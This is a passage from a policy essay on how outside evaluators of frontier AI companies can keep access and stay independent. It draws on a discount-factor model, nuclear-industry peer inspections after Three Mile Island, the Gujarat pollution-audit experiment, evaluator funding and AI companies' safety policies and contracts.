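In the same announcement, Anthropic said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Nvidia and five other companies then bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private placement, according to The Tech Portal. Hugging Face itself might own no Anthropic stock, so it could meet the condition as written while its parent, Nvidia, had money at stake in a favorable report. Nvidia also sells chips to AI developers and would lose business if an evaluation led one of them to train less.

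The conflict could also run the other way. Nvidia publishes more than 500 of its own AI models on Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026), so Anthropic might hesitate to show its training methods to a team that answers to a competitor. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that Nvidia works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a harsh report on either could look like a favor to the other. Fortune quoted a critic who expected Hugging Face to favor Nvidia, even without any conspiracy, because of "the dynamics of ownership". He was talking about Hugging Face's role as a host of models, but the argument applies at least as well to an evaluator, whose conclusions depend more on judgment.

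Hugging Face knows open models well, and having been the victim of OpenAI's agents gives it a reason to take such failures seriously. Anthropic could still use it as a verifier for narrow technical work where others can repeat the tests. But Nvidia's stake is a strong reason to choose someone else for judgments that the public has to take on trust.

Developers can buy testers too. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes software that businesses use to look for weaknesses in AI systems from many developers. Goodfire, which turned down OpenAI's reported interest, could receive another offer while its staff are studying OpenAI's models. METR and Transluce are nonprofits and have no shares to buy, but a developer could hire away the few staff members who know its systems best. An access agreement could require the verifier to announce any takeover offer from an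 AI company or its major suppliers, and let another evaluator take over unfinished work if the verifier is sold.

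## What keeps access going over time

An AI company's leaders must repeatedly decide whether to keep letting verifiers in, and the original reasons may no longer apply. Some benefits come only once, such as praise for announcing embedded evaluators or the calm that follows an outside review of a scandal. The company would keep most of these benefits even if the evaluators left the next day. Other benefits come every year, but only while access continues, such as a license that needs renewal, a lower insurance premium or a liability shield that lapses without a fresh audit.

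### What it costs to close

Suppose an AI company would gain G once by ending access, perhaps because it could release a model without waiting for a critical report, but would then lose b in every later year. Its owner cares less about money next year than about money today, and the discount factor, d, measures how much less. If d is 0.9, a loss of 10 next year counts as 9 today, and the same loss a year later counts as 8.1. Over all later years the losses are worth db + d²b + d³b and so on, which adds up to db/(1 − d). The company therefore stays open if

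G ≤ db / (1 − d)

With b at 10 and d at 0.9, the limit is 90. For an owner with d at 0.5, the limit is only 10, even though the yearly benefit is the same. An owner who is short of money or plans to sell soon might be that impatient. This may help explain why Twitter cut off researchers soon after a sale that left it deep in debt.

Praise for the announcement doesn't appear in the formula, because the company keeps that praise whether or not it keeps access going. Doubt about future benefits, however, lowers the limit. If each year there is a 20% chance that the yearly benefit disappears permanently, for instance because lawmakers repeal a rule, even the patient owner would multiply 0.9 by 0.8 and act as if d were 0.72. The limit would then fall from 90 to about 26.

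G also changes from year to year. It may be small while a verifier does routine work and jump when the verifier is about to publish a serious finding or a rival is about to release a better model. If G is 20 for nine years and 150 in the tenth, the patient owner grants access for nine years and withdraws it when the public most needs a verifier. Years of access in quiet times are therefore weak evidence that a company would keep granting it in a crisis.

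A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes a company for breaking a promise. An immediate penalty of 50 for closing access would raise the limit from 90 to 140 for the patient owner and from 10 to 60 for the impatient one. Immediate penalties are especially useful against impatient owners, who hardly care about losses years away.

### Four decades of nuclear inspections

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, US electricity companies had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. Its teams include experts from other power companies and review every US reactor about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The inspections have continued for more than four decades. INPO is less independent than most outside verifiers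 because the companies it inspects fund it together, but no single company controls it.

Access was less secure at first. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Senior executives responded by reviewing the organization and giving it more authority.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success. His title refers to the companies' belief that they shared one fate, since another bad accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. Devanney, an outspoken critic of US nuclear regulation, traces this belief to the Price-Anderson Act. The law makes the owners of all other reactors contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, an arrangement he calls a "suicide pact".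 But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, which a large power company could easily afford. Fear of losing public support, and with it the right to operate, was probably a bigger reason to create INPO. The maximum contribution has since risen to more than $150 million per reactor, so the companies now have a much stronger financial stake in each other's safety.

INPO renews the pressure every year at a conference for chief executives. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session in which they see the plants ranked from best to worst. The head of the worst plant has to face colleagues whose own businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident. If a company still ignores INPO's advice, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. CSIS lists leadership changes and even plant shutdowns as possible results.

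Nuclear companies have another yearly reason to cooperate, because INPO's ratings affect their insurance premiums. Devanney says it would be nearly impossible to insure a US plant that didn't belong to INPO.

The industry's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also sends its own inspectors and can close a plant. A company that left INPO would still face those inspections, which keeps G small. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure was much more effective once the regulator had acted. INPO had criticized the plant for years without getting the owner to fix its problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988, with the plant still closed, INPO's president sharply criticized the owner's management, and the owner's two top executives soon left.

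After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The oil industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, even though the commission had warned that the institute's lobbying made it a poor choice to police safety. A disaster can thus lead an industry to create an inspectorate that isn't independent.

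### What AI companies could copy

INPO's long life doesn't prove that its inspections made nuclear power safer, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The inspections can miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had caught the damage in time.

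INPO also keeps its reports confidential, which encourages plant staff to admit mistakes but prevents the public from checking INPO's judgment. When a public interest group tried to get safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could withhold them. The public can at least rely on the commission, which does its own inspections. An AI version of INPO would operate without such a regulator, and if it kept its reports secret, the public would learn even less than it did from METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

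Competition is another difference. In 1979 most US power companies were regional monopolies, so they lost little by teaching each other how to run a reactor. AI companies could lose customers if a rival's engineers inspected their training methods. They also feel less threatened by each other's failures, because a company may gain business when a rival's model misbehaves. But they share some regulatory risk, since the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers several of them.

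The private ranking would be easier to copy. Although METR avoided comparing companies in its Frontier Risk Report, it could show their chief executives a comparison privately. But a low rank would have less effect without insurers or a regulator to act on it.

### Does access last because verifiers are lenient?

Access can also last for the bad reason that the verifier never finds anything the company minds. G stays low when the verifier is lenient, because the company gains little by getting rid of that verifier.

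Plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, though the audit rules otherwise looked strict. Since 1996 a court order had required certain highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. Auditors measured emissions three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. A plant that didn't submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

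Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if the plants did neither. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
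- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the average cost of an audit plus a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

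Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings normally vary. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

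Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more honestly at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat measurements would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired, as would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

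### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly, which resembles Gujarat's old system. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic that it could lose. Accountants have faced the same conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding evaluators are unsettled and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide.

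METR is closer to Gujarat's new system because companies don't pay it. Most of its funding comes from donations, including from The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a little income from a contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations that come from employees of frontier AI companies or are made at their direction. This removes much of the financial reason to please Anthropic or OpenAI.

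Donors can create other pressures. Several of METR's funders support work on the dangers of AI, so alarming results might help it raise money. METR has also received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. No public evidence shows that either fact changed a finding. METR has a wide range of donors, which makes it less dependent on any one, and it discloses their names so readers can judge for themselves.

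Even when donations fund an evaluator, AI companies still choose who evaluates them, and METR depends on those companies for access. A reader of METR's Frontier Risk Report commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant in the new audit system couldn't reject its assigned auditor.

METR's recent public work doesn't look especially lenient. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Among other things, METR objected that the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic still let METR begin a much deeper investigation three months later, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

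METR was equally cautious about more alarming evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence of how much the company as a whole had sped up, according to Infobae. An evaluator that wanted to alarm its donors might have given that figure more weight.

These examples don't rule out subtler leniency. Tom's Guide reported that METR let Anthropic review and edit the summary of its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. METR has also admitted that its need for good relationships influenced some of its decisions about the Frontier Risk Report. Outsiders can't tell how much harsher METR would have been if it hadn't needed the companies to invite it back.

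AI companies could test this by adopting more of the Gujarat reforms. They could pay into a shared fund and let an independent body assign evaluators at random from a qualified list. A second group could then repeat a fifth of the tests without knowing the first group's results. This would be practical for standard tests, such as measuring how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but harder for questions that need specialist skills, because only one or two groups may be able to answer them.

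Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder still, because nobody can directly measure how much AI will accelerate research next year. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again. METR's team had some internal disagreements about Anthropic's acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A second team could honestly reach a different answer, so an evaluator shouldn't lose pay just because the two disagree. The second team would still be useful if both had to explain their reasoning.

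Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Under their proposal, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the accountants of listed companies. Such a body could check AI auditors' work, as the repeat measurements did for auditors in Gujarat, if it had enough access to redo some of that work.

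### A policy the company can rewrite

Even an honest, well-funded verifier needs the company to keep its promises. Promises in a company's own policy are easy to break because the company can change the policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it plans to adopt as its models become more capable. In the original version, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

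A careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it, which is one defense of the change. That was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, but pausing was then a more distant prospect. By 2026 Anthropic could have lost far more by pausing. In the formula, G had grown and the policy contained nothing to offset it.

The rewrite dropped a promise, but the new version also relies on regular risk reports, which give outsiders something to check. METR's criticism in May concerned one of these reports.

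Anthropic still decides for itself how the policy applies. After METR's November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra said Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. ETV Bharat reported that the analysis McCandlish promised is also supposed to cover where the company stands against the policy and describe new safety and security measures. Anthropic could make such policies more binding by announcing changes several months before they take effect and letting its evaluators comment in the meantime. Evaluators could also keep reporting for a year after a change on whether the company would have met the old version.

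### Contract terms

A contract is harder to change than a policy because the verifier has to consent, but a fixed-term contract protects the verifier only until it expires. A contract that ran for a year after the first report would be safer than one like Transluce's six-week pilot, because the company couldn't respond to criticism by immediately declining to renew.

Even a long contract may be hard to enforce. If a company shut out a nonprofit that charges nothing, the nonprofit would lose little money, so a court would probably award little in damages. US courts also rarely force two organizations to keep working closely together, and they won't enforce an agreed penalty that is far out of proportion to the likely loss. A company could make a stronger commitment by paying several years of evaluation costs into an independent fund upfront, with no right to a refund, so that ending access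 would save it no money.

Publication rights make it harder for a company to end access quietly, because the verifier can tell the public what happened. But they can also increase the temptation to end it, since a damaging report is worse for the company if the public can read it. The right to publish should therefore continue after access ends. The company would then gain less by ending access, because the verifier could still publish a report on everything it had already seen.

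The right to report refusals is easier for a company to grant, because the company doesn't have to reveal any secrets. Transluce has this right in its pilot at OpenAI. If OpenAI became less open in a later assessment, readers could see the change by comparing the refusals in the two reports. The comparison would be less informative if OpenAI refused many requests for vague security reasons, since readers would struggle to tell caution from concealment. Transluce's explanation of how each refusal affected its work therefore matters at least as much as the number of refusals.

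An appeal to a board committee takes the decision away from the managers whose work is under review. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to stop a release. But when OpenAI reorganized in 2025, almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the committee answers to people who share responsibility for the company's commercial success. The committee would be a more convincing appeal body if it published how many disputes it had heard and how often it had sided with the evaluators.

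### Shared standards and statutes

A shared standard such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 makes agreements easier to compare. Evaluators, including METR, helped write AEF-1, according to METR's *Careers* page. They know which restrictions cause problems, though they also stand to gain from wider access.

AEF-1 doesn't penalize a company that falls short. Transluce has promised only to document its conditions using the standard, so its report could describe poor conditions accurately without improving them. Companies would have more reason to meet the standard if leading evaluators refused to work on worse terms. A company could still hire a less demanding evaluator, but it would lose the credibility of a respected one. Large customers and insurers could add to the pressure by accepting only assessments that met the standard.

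A statute can bind every company and every later owner, and it can create recurring benefits. For example, a license that expires each year without a new audit gives the company a reason to let the auditor back in, even long after the last scandal. But lawmakers can repeal a statute, and regulators can be slow to enforce it, as Twitter's researchers found. Companies may also offer only what the law requires.

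A legal duty can keep verifiers coming back for years without making their reports honest, as happened with Gujarat's audits. A law on AI audits therefore also needs to settle who picks the auditor, who pays and who rechecks the work. California's SB 813 bans payment that depends on the result, but it doesn't require audits. So a developer that wants one can still look for a lenient verifier and reward it by hiring it again the next year.
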